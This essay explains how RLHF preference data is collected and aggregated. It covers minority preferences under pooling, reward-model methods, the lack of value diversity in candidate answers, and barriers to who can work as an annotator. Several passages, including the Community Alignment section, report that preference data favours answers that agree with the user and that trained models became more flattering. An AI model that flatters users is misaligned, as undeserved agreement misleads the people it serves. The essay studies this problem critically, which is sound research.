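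Companies that collect more than one rating per answer often reduce them to a single verdict before training, which can further reduce a minority's influence. In the narrow pool, A wins 66 per cent of individual ratings, and it keeps that share if the company trains on every rating. If three raters judge each pair and the majority decides, A wins 73 per cent of the verdicts. If the company keeps only unanimous verdicts, it discards two-thirds of its pairs, and A wins 88 per cent of the rest.

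Ali and colleagues, who trained the models described earlier on different groups' ratings, also compared five ways of handling disagreement about whether an answer was toxic. The middle column below is an estimate from their totals of 5,475 toxicity ratings and 1,761 answers, about 15 per cent of which had no disagreement.

| Method | Ratings or verdicts available for training | Change in toxicity |
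|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's verdict | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous verdicts | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But the method that worked best had three times as much data as majority voting, and the one that worked worst had about a seventh as much. They note that requiring unanimity leaves fewer examples. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from preserving disagreement.

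Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare because both produce one rating per answer, and averaging did clearly better. Even this difference may have little to do with minorities. With about three raters and a five-point scale, ties must have been common, and the researchers broke them at random, which would explain why majority voting barely beat using a single rater. Averaging loses less information, whether raters differ because of their values or because of carelessness.

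Toxicity scores also don't measure whether anyone's minority preference survived. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the outvoted raters which model they preferred. Keeping every rating is still a sensible default, since it costs nothing extra once a company has paid for the ratings. But it only avoids enlarging the majority's lead before training. In the example, the chatbot would still give A more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

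### Separate reward models

To do more for group 2, a company has to stop treating all the ratings as one person's. Chakraborty and colleagues train several reward models, each for a different kind of rater, without needing to know the groups in advance. They use a standard procedure, expectation-maximisation, which alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices and retraining each model on the ratings of the people assigned to it. Because the procedure sorts people by their choices, it doesn't depend on age, race or sex, which predict individual ratings poorly.

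The simplest way to use separate reward models is to give each group its own chatbot. Group 1 would get answer A and group 2 would get answer B. In a population split 80/20, 82 per cent of users would then get the answer they prefer, compared with 66 per cent under pooling. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that separate reward models fit different groups of workers better, but leaves open whether the gain justifies the extra computing.

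*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that chatbots should adapt to individuals, because no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. It points out that someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a chatbot that is wrong for them in all three respects.

Personal models cost more to train and store, and they require the company to know something about each user. They also leave less data to train each model, which is worst for small groups. The benefit may be small, since adapting the model to each person added little in *PRISM-X*. Shirali and colleagues note that a single model may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a weapon just because a user wants it to.

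### One chatbot for groups that disagree

If everyone must share a chatbot, the company has to combine the groups' scores. Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, borrows an egalitarian principle from economics and chooses the chatbot that gives the worst-off group the highest expected score. The method doesn't account for group size, so once the company has enough ratings from group 2 to learn its preferences, recruiting more of its members doesn't change which chatbot is chosen.

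Choosing the chatbot that is best for the worst-off group requires comparing one group's scores with another's, and the ratings alone don't provide a way to do that. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so the company has to choose a zero point for each group, and any choice fits the ratings equally well. If it puts zero midway between the scores of answers A and B, the best chatbot for the worst-off group gives each answer half the time. If it puts zero at each group's less preferred answer, the best chatbot gives A 61 per cent of the time.

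Shirali and colleagues proved that only weighted averages of the groups' scores avoid this problem, and they recommend weighting people equally. With groups of equal size, the average gap is (1.39 − 2.20) / 2, or −0.41, so B wins. With an 80/20 split, it is 0.67, so A wins. Averaging still overrides one group's preference, but adding a badly written answer C can't change whether A or B wins.

Averaging also requires assuming that people who choose more consistently care more. Group 2 has the larger gap because 90 per cent of its choices go the same way. But nearly everyone would choose a correctly spelled answer over one with a typo, even though few people would care much.

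Learning the average also takes a lot of data. Suppose one member of each group rates every pair, and the company trains only on pairs where the two agree. Both choose A 8 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.1) and both choose B 18 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.9). The resulting gap is ln(0.08/0.18), or −0.81, exactly twice the average. The method works, but it discards 74 per cent of the pairs. Shirali and colleagues proved that no method that trains the chatbot directly, as DPO does, can use the discarded pairs and still be sure of finding the right answer. The alternative is to train separate reward models and average their scores.

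*APPA* (2026) adjusts each group's weight during training according to how well the model has been serving it. The worst-served group did up to 28 per cent better than under simple averaging, and in most cases overall performance was higher than when training considered only that group. The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the method has not yet been extended to longer writing.

These methods are still mainly research projects. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, nobody had applied methods from voting theory or other pluralistic approaches to broadly available models by mid-2026. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that treats the choice between such methods as a value judgement rather than a technical detail. This also applies to ordinary pooling, since a company that pools its ratings has chosen a voting rule even if it never discussed one. The company can switch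 to another rule later only if it records which rater made each comparison.

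## What if none of the answers on offer reflects a rater's values?

Someone who types "I'm struggling with a loss" into a chatbot might want a reply that draws on their faith, or a secular one, such as a reminder that healing takes time. A company can recruit raters of every religion, but if all the candidate answers are secular, religious raters can only pick the one they dislike least. The preference data contains no sign that anyone wanted a religious reply, so the reward model can't learn that preference.

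Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They argue that chatbots answer everyday questions with much the same values, so a company that wants to learn from varied raters also has to vary the candidate answers. They have good evidence that models leave out some kinds of answer, but weaker evidence about how many people want those answers.

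### Comparing people with models

The study measures values on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties, national pride and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give more weight to reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values, which favour environmental protection, gender equality, tolerance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in public decisions.

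The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, and chose between four answers to each. Two answers reflected opposite ends of a value dimension, the third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70 per cent of the prompts used one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions.

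The researchers gave each choice 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's points on each dimension. In every country the scores centred on "balanced", but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values.

Twenty-one models answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or self-expressive than a balanced answer. Nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values in English, and did so less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

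### What the 41 per cent figure means

Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers align with only 41 per cent of human preferences. They calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of two dimensions and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. Someone who reached the minimum on one dimension but fell just short on the other counted as unmatched. If 64 per cent of people reached the minimum on each dimension, and the two dimensions were unrelated, about 41 per cent would reach both (0.64 × 0.64).

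People's scores also rest on very few choices. A participant would see about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if evenly split. Americans chose Llama's default answer 61 per cent of the time, and the main analysis drops those choices, which leaves fewer than three per dimension. If people picked at random among the other three answers, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so they would also spread across all four combinations. Each model's score averages its answers to all the prompts, so it varies much less. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models, although chance can't explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

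The popularity of the default answer also complicates the claim that models fail most people. Italians chose it 53 per cent of the time, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. The researchers left it out of their analysis because it usually had secular-rational or self-expression values, which would have given people two answers of that kind to choose from. When they included it, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and opinion stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. People may also have liked the default answer for its style.

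The two dimensions did not explain differences between countries, perhaps because the prompts were ordinary. For prompts like these, a company might find most of the variation on both dimensions within a single country. Prompts about religion or abortion could well give a different result.

### How often do models offer an alternative?

For collecting preference data, the more important finding is how often a set of candidate answers gives raters a real choice. Averaged over the models, only 15 per cent of four-answer sets included a traditional answer, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. (The paper's text says that 60 to 80 per cent of sets had no answer of one of these kinds, but the averages imply 85 per cent for traditional answers and 70 for survival ones.)

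The usual method generates each answer independently, so a rare kind of answer seldom appears. If p is the chance that one answer is traditional, the chance of getting at least one in a set of four is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If every prompt is alike, a 15 per cent chance that a set of four answers includes one reflecting a rater's values implies that p, the chance for a single answer, is about 4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that making the model choose its words more randomly didn't reliably widen the range of values in its answers. All four answers can still give the same advice in different words.

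Taking answers from several models may not help much either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

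These scores are less striking than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same sort of prose. But the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

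Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Of the answers from 43 of the study's models, 90 per cent compared time to a river. At that rate, four independent answers would all make this comparison about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴), and a rater who preferred a different metaphor would have none to choose. But people might compare time to a river just as often, and neither paper has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

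### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". Because the model writes all four together, it can make each one different from the others.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" and GPT-4o's four independent replies all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers instead asked for four replies at once, one suggested trying just five minutes of work, while another defended taking a break because life isn't all about productivity. A rater who chooses between those two replies reveals something about their values.

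The new method raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30 to 53 per cent, although neither kind of answer was named in the instruction. On the simple assumption above, a company would need about 23 independent answers for a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one. Still, nearly half of the sets produced with the new method had no survival-oriented answer.

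Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, likewise found that requesting several answers in one pass gives more variety than independent sampling, at comparable quality. However, they measured variety in wording and reasoning steps, not in values. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors to encourage originality, the answers became more varied by their numerical measures and relied less on the most common idea, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. A company that uses negatively correlated sampling should therefore check that its answers differ in substance.

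### Can training pick up the difference?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better candidate answers lead to different models by building three sets of preference data from about 5,500 PRISM prompts. The first set had four independent answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B, the second had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had four answers that Llama generated together to make them diverse. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer that best fitted one value, such as tradition.

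The researchers trained two Llama models on each set, and the same judge compared the trained models with the untrained ones. The table shows the larger Llama's win rate after a first round of training on the chosen answers, followed by DPO. A win rate of 50 per cent means that training made no difference.

| Value the judge rewarded | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Deliberately diverse answers, one model |
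|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Across four training methods, four values and two model sizes, the diverse answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. This is probably because when all four answers express the same values, the judge has to choose at random, and training on random choices teaches the model nothing about values.

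This may help explain why models trained on PRISM's ratings became wordier and more flattering in *PRISM-X*. If the answers differed more in length and tone than in values, raters could express little beyond their preferences about length and tone.

The experiment used the judge instead of human raters, and the judge matched the researchers' own labels about 86 per cent of the time on the traditional dimension and 78 per cent on the survival dimension. Since the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, its errors don't undermine the finding that models learn more from varied answers. But the experiment can't show that traditional people would like the "traditional" model. It also simulates raters who all want the same thing, whereas a majority of real raters can still outvote a religious answer when one is among the candidates.

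### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About 66 per cent of the comparisons are not in English, compared with 1 per cent of the 27,172 in PRISM. For the first message in each conversation, raters chose among Llama's default answer and three deliberately diverse ones. For later messages, all four were deliberately diverse.

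At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagree. Raters also explained 44 per cent of their choices in writing. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of DPO, uses the dataset to test training on varied preferences.

However, the researchers told Llama to avoid politics, human rights, and mental and emotional health when it wrote the shared prompts. That probably rules out the grieving user, along with many of the questions on which values differ most. Raters could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but then there were usually no other raters' choices to compare with theirs.

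The raters were also less representative than the people in the YouGov survey. They needed some English because the instructions were in English, and 69 per cent of the Indian raters were men. The researchers picked a subset of 2,215 raters who roughly matched their countries on age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't match them on education.

### Do these raters reward flattery less?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues compared Community Alignment with two older datasets, one from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness and one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out ties.

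| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap in points | Agreed more, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Community Alignment, suggest that representative pools and more diverse answers may better capture people's dislike of undeserved agreement. Their comparison can't show which of these helped, if either did, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions.

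Ties partly explain why the gap is smaller in Community Alignment. One model wrote all its answers, and in 70 per cent of pairs both answers agreed with the user equally. If raters had picked the more agreeable answer in 59 per cent of the remaining pairs, as in the other datasets, the gap would still have been only about 5 points. Something else must explain why it was only 1.5 points.

Language doesn't seem to be the reason, since the gap was just 0.7 points among the English comparisons. Subject matter might be, because Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and how users see themselves, and fewer about facts. But the gap was also smaller when users made correct factual claims, at 4 points compared with about 14 in each of the older datasets. The instructions may matter too. Meta told raters to rely solely on their own opinions, while Anthropic's raters chose the more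 helpful answer. Many of Meta's prompts were also prewritten, and people may enjoy agreement less when it is aimed at someone else.

There is little evidence that the raters were different. When users made false factual claims, Americans in Community Alignment still favoured the more agreeable answer by 10 points, though this result comes from only 375 comparisons. PRISM's raters came from many more countries, but the models trained on their ratings still produced flattery.

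Agreeing with the user is also often appropriate. When the grader counted only unwarranted agreement, the gap was 2.3 points for Anthropic's data, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment. So even the older datasets favor unwarranted agreement only slightly, although training could amplify this preference.

### Values as a model imagines them

Llama generated the answers in both the YouGov survey and the dataset, so raters chose among a model's imitations of what would appeal to people with different values. One of its replies to the procrastinating user began "As someone who values productivity", which is odd coming from a chatbot and may not be what a productive person wants to read. Religious raters might reject a religious reply because it reads like an outsider's imitation, and a company could then wrongly conclude that they prefer secular answers.

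An instruction to represent "diverse values" also leaves the choice of values to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested for only two broad dimensions, and they acknowledge that their evidence is weaker for the remedy than for the problem. Adding several traditional answers could also change which of two secular answers wins under ordinary pooling.

Raters could supply some of the missing answers themselves. Before the main survey, the researchers ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better answer if none of those offered suited them, and they also wrote their own replies to four prompts. Asking for written answers on every comparison would be slow and expensive, but a company could add a "none of these" button and ask only when a rater pressed it. If religious raters kept pressing it on prompts about grief, the company would know from their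 written answers what to add.

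## Who can get annotation work, and who is shut out?

Before rating a chatbot's answers, a person usually has to live in an accepted country, read the right language, prove their identity, have an account that can receive the money, own a suitable device and pass a test. A growing share of the work also requires a professional qualification. Some of these requirements improve the data, but several have little to do with whether someone's opinion of a chatbot is useful. The requirements also tend to exclude the same people: those who are poor, live far from big cities or don't speak a major European language. A company can partly correct its data when a group has too few raters, but it can't do so when the group has none.

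### Routes into the work

The best-known route into annotation work is an online marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, where clients post tasks and anyone with an eligible account can take them. Marketplaces can supply large numbers of workers. More than 50,000 of them labelled the 14 million images in ImageNet, the dataset behind a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition.

Other raters work for outsourcing firms, which hire and train them and often seat them in an office. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues studied both routes in *Where does AI come from?* (2025). They collected more than 3,600 questionnaires from workers in France, Madagascar, Spain and Latin America, and visited four data companies in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital. Their fieldwork ran from 2018 to 2022, so it covers annotation in general rather than annotation for chatbots.

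The two routes now overlap. A French platform in the study began as a local version of Mechanical Turk but later started managing its workers more closely. Clickworker and Appen, two international marketplaces, now also offer to recruit, train and supervise a group for a particular project. Clients like this because an anonymous crowd is hard to monitor, and because they don't want to show confidential material to strangers. The change also affects who gets in, because newcomers can look for tasks themselves on an open marketplace, but somebody has to pick them for a managed project.

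Each hiring route favours different people. Marketplace workers need their own equipment but can live anywhere the platform accepts. An office can provide a computer and a connection, but only to people who can travel to it. A company that hires all its Malagasy raters through one firm in Antananarivo will recruit very few farmers.

The third route, vendors of expert labour, has grown quickly since 2025 and has the strictest entry requirements.

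### Country and language

Platforms and clients can both exclude workers by country. The French platform recruits only residents of France. On Mechanical Turk, each client can restrict a task by location, as Anthropic did when it limited its rating work to the United States. Tubaro and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate that three-quarters of Mechanical Turk's workers already live there.

Workers can also lose access without much warning, as happened when Scale AI's crowd platform, Remotasks, stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024. Any project that relied on Remotasks for Kenyan raters would have lost all of them at once, even if it had carefully balanced its pool.

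Opening a platform to a country or region does not produce a cross-section of its people. Venezuelans turned to online annotation work in large numbers after their economy collapsed in the mid-2010s. If a company advertises to all of Latin America and takes whoever applies, it may end up with many Venezuelans and few Chileans, because Venezuelans have fewer alternatives.

Language narrows the pool further and partly determines which countries get the work. Tubaro and colleagues found that French technology companies often look for workers in poorer French-speaking countries such as Madagascar, many of them former colonies. About 26 per cent of Madagascar's people speak French, so a task in French excludes nearly three-quarters of the population. Those who do speak it are probably more educated and urban than the rest, since few Malagasy people grow up speaking French at home.

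Requiring English also shuts people out, and it excludes even more of them. PRISM admitted only English speakers, and even the multilingual Community Alignment gave its instructions in English. English instructions are a strange obstacle in a project meant to learn what Indians or Brazilians want from a chatbot in their own language. Translating them would cost little compared with collecting the ratings, although the company would also need staff who could answer questions and check the work in each language.

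### Identity and payment

Platforms check identity because one person might open several accounts, or claim to live in a country where the work pays better. Either would distort a study of what people in different countries think, for example by counting opinions from elsewhere as Canadian. But a check that requires a passport, a matching address and a good camera also rejects honest people who lack one of them.

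Workers also need pay in a form they can use. For years, Amazon paid Mechanical Turk workers in many countries only in gift-card credit, which they couldn't use for rent. These workers were eligible, but a platform that pays this way will mostly attract people who don't depend on the earnings. A list of accepted countries therefore overstates how many countries a platform can recruit from.

People may get around these obstacles by sharing an account or borrowing someone else's bank details, but this makes the data less reliable. The age, sex and location on file then describe the account's owner, who may not be the person doing the rating.

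### Working on a phone

Munir and colleagues argue that annotation tools favour wealthier workers in rich countries because developers design them for desktop computers. They estimate that about 60 per cent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and conclude that this "mobile penalty" makes most annotation tasks unusable for these people.

The main study they cite supports a milder conclusion. For *Mobilizing Crowdwork* (2022), Dutta, Linder and colleagues collected 519 tasks from Mechanical Turk in June 2021 and took screenshots of each on a phone. They could assess only 261, mainly because many of the others linked to surveys on outside websites. They rated each of these as good, fair or poor on seven characteristics, such as how long it took, how much material it contained and whether the worker had to leave the page to look something up. The table shows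 the results for five types of task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Ratings that were good | Ratings that were good or fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 81 | 44% | 84% |
| Surveys | 8 | 57% | 80% |
| Classifying text | 14 | 58% | 76% |
| Finding information | 77 | 37% | 69% |
| Writing or creating content | 28 | 37% | 53% |

These figures are shares of ratings, not of tasks, so a task could do well on six characteristics and still be impossible because of the seventh. The researchers based most of the ratings on screenshots and didn't have people attempt the work. Still, "most tasks are unusable" overstates these figures. The study examined tasks on one American website, so it is weak evidence of how many people in poorer countries have only a phone.

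Comparing chatbot answers would probably be among the harder jobs to do on a phone. Choosing A or B takes only one tap, but the rater has to read two or more long answers and remember the first while scrolling through the second. Dutta and colleagues rated text poorly when it required a lot of scrolling. If the rater must also explain the choice in writing or check a fact on another website, the job becomes more like the types at the bottom of the table.

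The obstacle is partly task design. About 75 per cent of the tasks could have been split into smaller pieces, but the clients had split only 3 per cent. About 7 per cent of the original 519 tasks blocked phones. A company could show shorter answers, let raters swipe between them and accept spoken explanations. Munir and colleagues mention a project that used spoken labels so that farmers who couldn't read could take part. But a company can't shorten everything, because raters who see only short answers can't teach a model to write a good long one.

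Surveys of existing workers are a poor way to measure how many people the device requirement excludes. Dutta and colleagues cite an estimate that around 7 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers use a smartphone because they have no other suitable device, but this counts only people who managed to work on a phone and leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. The same paper cites figures showing that 77 per cent of American adults own a laptop or desktop computer, compared with 59 per cent of those earning under $30,000 a year. Even in the United States, requiring a computer would therefore exclude 23 per cent of adults overall and 41 per cent of this poorer group.

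*Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi language technology, reports that the share of Indian households with a smartphone rose from 36 per cent in 2018 to 74.8 per cent in 2022. It suggests that this lets people on low incomes who speak only a local language do annotation work. They could be a large new source of raters if companies offer tasks in their languages that work on a phone. But in a household with only one smartphone, the husband may take it to work, leaving his wife unable to use it for annotation.

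### When the family decides

Some people meet every formal requirement and still can't work freely. For *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed* (2022), Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues interviewed and observed low-income women in India who used a crowd work platform. They found that getting permission from their families was a major difficulty, and that some women worked in secret. The paper also describes benefits, including more confidence and independence.

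*Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) summarises earlier research in India that found husbands supervising their wives' crowd work and often taking the income. Besides affecting the women, this may distort preference data. If a husband is watching while his wife judges how a chatbot should answer a question about divorce, she may choose the answer he would approve of. The dataset would still record her choice as an Indian woman's opinion, and consistency checks would miss the problem if she gave the same answer every time.

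These studies are qualitative, so they can show that something happens but not how often. For example, they don't measure how many women never asked for permission because they knew it would be refused. But they may help explain why most of Community Alignment's Indian raters were men.

A company could make the work easier to fit around these constraints, for example by offering short sessions that workers can stop at any time, but it would still miss women whose families object to any paid work. Recruiting through women's organisations might reach some of them, though probably favouring women who are already unusually independent.

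### Tests and track records

Most clients want some evidence that a worker will take the job seriously, and a past record is the easiest kind to check. Dutta and colleagues ran a separate survey of Mechanical Turk workers and admitted only those who had completed at least 10,000 tasks, with an approval rate of at least 98 per cent. At 30 seconds a task, a newcomer would need about 83 hours of work to qualify, and would have to do it for clients with less strict requirements.

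That rule made sense for a study of experienced workers' habits. Applied to preference data, it would fill the pool with people who treat the site as a job and are good at giving clients what they want. Anthropic's "master" qualification probably had a similar effect. People who joined early, have plenty of free time and live where most tasks are available will find both rules easier to meet, even though neither mentions age, education or nationality.

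A reading test is reasonable for raters who will compare long answers, and a test of medical knowledge is reasonable for those who will check doses. A test of judgement, however, favours people who agree with whoever wrote the answer key. If the question is which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder, the key contains the writer's opinion, and applicants who share it will pass. A company that wants varied opinions should therefore test applicants' attention and comprehension, but not their taste.

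### Filters that remove the same people

Requirements for annotation work shrink the pool of potential workers less when they exclude many of the same people. Suppose that in one country 20 per cent of adults read English well, 30 per cent own a computer and 40 per cent have an account that can receive foreign payments. If these traits were unrelated, only 2.4 per cent of adults would have all three (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4). In reality, they usually go together. At the extreme, everyone who reads English well also has a computer and an account, and 20 per cent of adults qualify.

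In the second case, the company has eight times as many potential raters, but they all come from the most privileged fifth of the country. It could easily fill a national quota, and even balance it by age and sex, without recruiting anyone who had ever been poor.

The number of countries in a dataset is therefore a weak measure of its breadth. English-speaking graduates in Lagos, Manila and São Paulo may have more in common with one another than with people in the countryside nearby. If most of the variation in values lies within countries, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found for everyday questions, a company might learn more by removing one obstacle to annotation work in a country where it already recruits than by adding another country.

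### From generalists to experts

In 2025 developers began to want more specialist raters. In September Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 generalists who produced and rated data for its chatbot, and said it would enlarge its team of specialists tenfold. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and bankers to train AI, said in October that it had about 30,000 contractors. Surge AI and Scale AI also recruit specialists.

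In 2022 an ordinary careful reader could tell that one summary was better than another. As models improved, more of their mistakes became invisible to anyone without training in the subject. Someone who can't follow a proof may reward one that only looks right. Paying a mathematician far more for each rating can then be good value, because a non-expert's rating may be worse than no rating.

Headline numbers overstate how many people do the rating, though. Mercor said it was paying its 30,000 contractors more than $1.5 million a day, an average of about $50 each. Few lawyers or doctors would do a day's work for that, so most of the contractors were probably not working on any given day. A small part of the pool may supply most of the data, as happened with Anthropic's early raters.

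Hiring only specialists narrows the pool, but this is often harmless when the question has a right answer. For example, a mathematician's nationality makes little difference when checking a proof. Location matters more in medicine, because a doctor in Boston may not know which diseases are common around a rural clinic in Zimbabwe, or which drugs the clinic keeps in stock. Subjects like this benefit from having experts from many places.

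The bigger risk is that experts hired for their knowledge will also decide matters of value. Suppose a doctor rates two answers about whether to continue treating a dying parent. She is well qualified to judge which one describes the treatment correctly. If the answers also differ in how much say they give the family, her rating will reflect her opinion on that as well, and the reward model can't separate her medical judgment from her values. Since the InstructGPT and Anthropic pools of 2022 already consisted mostly of graduates, replacing them with doctors and lawyers would move the average rater even further from the average user.

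Credentials also miss some kinds of expertise. Munir and colleagues argue that annotation projects often prefer professional certificates to knowledge gained from experience. One study they cite asked academic or clinical experts how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts, and the experts often overestimated their understanding. In another, people from a region flagged exaggerated pictures of it as harmful, while outsiders considered the same pictures representative. A developer that hired only people with degrees would have had the wrong raters in both cases.

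Companies can keep using specialists for hard technical questions, but this is a reason to use separate pools of raters for separate jobs, as Coyne recommends, and to keep paying for the pool that judges values. The danger is that they won't, because hiring a mathematician improves benchmark results within weeks, while there is no standard test for whether a chatbot's manners suit people in Harare.

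### What happened when researchers tried to recruit widely

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited participants from around the world through Prolific, a commercial platform. They found that outside the US and the UK, Prolific's workers were heavily concentrated in Europe and North America, and that a few countries dominated each continent's total. If they had opened the study to everyone, the most active countries would have filled it. So they ran 33 separate country studies, one for each country with more than one eligible worker, and set quotas to give each region similar numbers. Where possible, they also balanced each country by gender.

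Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) puts it at over 65 per cent white and over 40 per cent from the US and the UK.

PRISM's concentration on the US and the UK was partly deliberate. Prolific could supply samples matched to the census only for those two countries, and each sample needed at least 300 people to be statistically sound. Two such samples make up 40 per cent of a dataset of 1,500, which the researchers accepted because they wanted to study at least two countries in depth. That left at most 900 people for the other 33 country studies, an average of about 27 each. If 60 per cent of 27 people prefer an answer, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so researchers can learn very little from PRISM about most individual countries.

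PRISM's total of 75 countries of birth also overstates its reach. It had 33 country studies plus those for the US and the UK, so at least 40 of the 75 countries had no study of their own. Some participants had out-of-date details on Prolific, but many of the people born in those countries had presumably moved abroad. A Ghanaian who has lived in London for 20 years can add a valuable perspective, but asking them isn't the same as asking someone who lives in Ghana.

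PRISM's participants were also unusually familiar with language models. In late 2023, about 89 per cent said they were somewhat or very familiar with them, and 84 per cent had used one, either directly or inside another product. People who have never used a chatbot may want quite different things from one, and they will rarely volunteer for a study about chatbots on a website for online workers.

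In *PLURAL*, Agarwal and colleagues turned an international values survey into artificial preference data and trained models for five countries. They recruited 176 people through Prolific (75 in Brazil, 68 in India and 33 in Japan) to judge whether the models' answers reflected their country's values. Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to run the test there, so the models for those two countries were evaluated only by another model.

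Even where the researchers could recruit, they doubted that such small groups would be representative, so they asked people which answer was more typical of their country's values rather than which they preferred. This is a reasonable way to get more out of a small sample. An urban graduate may know that most of her compatriots are more religious than she is, though she may also be wrong about them. Lerner, Ash and colleagues found with American raters that asking people what others think can produce different group patterns from asking what they think themselves.

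Malaysians and Zimbabweans are not especially hard to find. The survey behind *PLURAL* covers 92 countries, including these two, and its trained interviewers usually question at least 1,200 people face to face in each. Munir and colleagues cite research arguing that when people are called "hard to reach", the difficulty often has more to do with the platform and the researchers' methods than with the people. They suggest recruiting through channels that communities already use, such as WhatsApp groups.

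That criticism is fair, but reaching people in other ways is slower and more expensive. Interviewers who visit homes can ask a few dozen questions every few years, while a developer may want thousands of comparisons within a month. WhatsApp groups are cheaper, but their members often know one another and may therefore think alike. A researcher with a small budget will usually still choose Prolific, though a company with billions of dollars in revenue has less justification for doing so.

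### What weighting can and can't repair

When a group is underrepresented in the rater pool, the usual remedy is to give its members' ratings more weight. Suppose a company has 1,000 raters, and only 20 belong to a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population. A proportional pool would include 100 of them, so the company gives each of the 20 raters a weight of 5. To keep the total weight at 1,000, it gives each of the other 980 a weight of 900/980, or about 0.92.

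The pool now has the right proportions, but it is less informative than it looks because so much depends on a few people. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (20 × 5² + 980 × 0.92²) ≈ 754

Weighting has reduced the company's effective sample size by about a quarter. That is tolerable for an estimate of the whole population, since the standard error rises only from about 1.6 points to 1.8.

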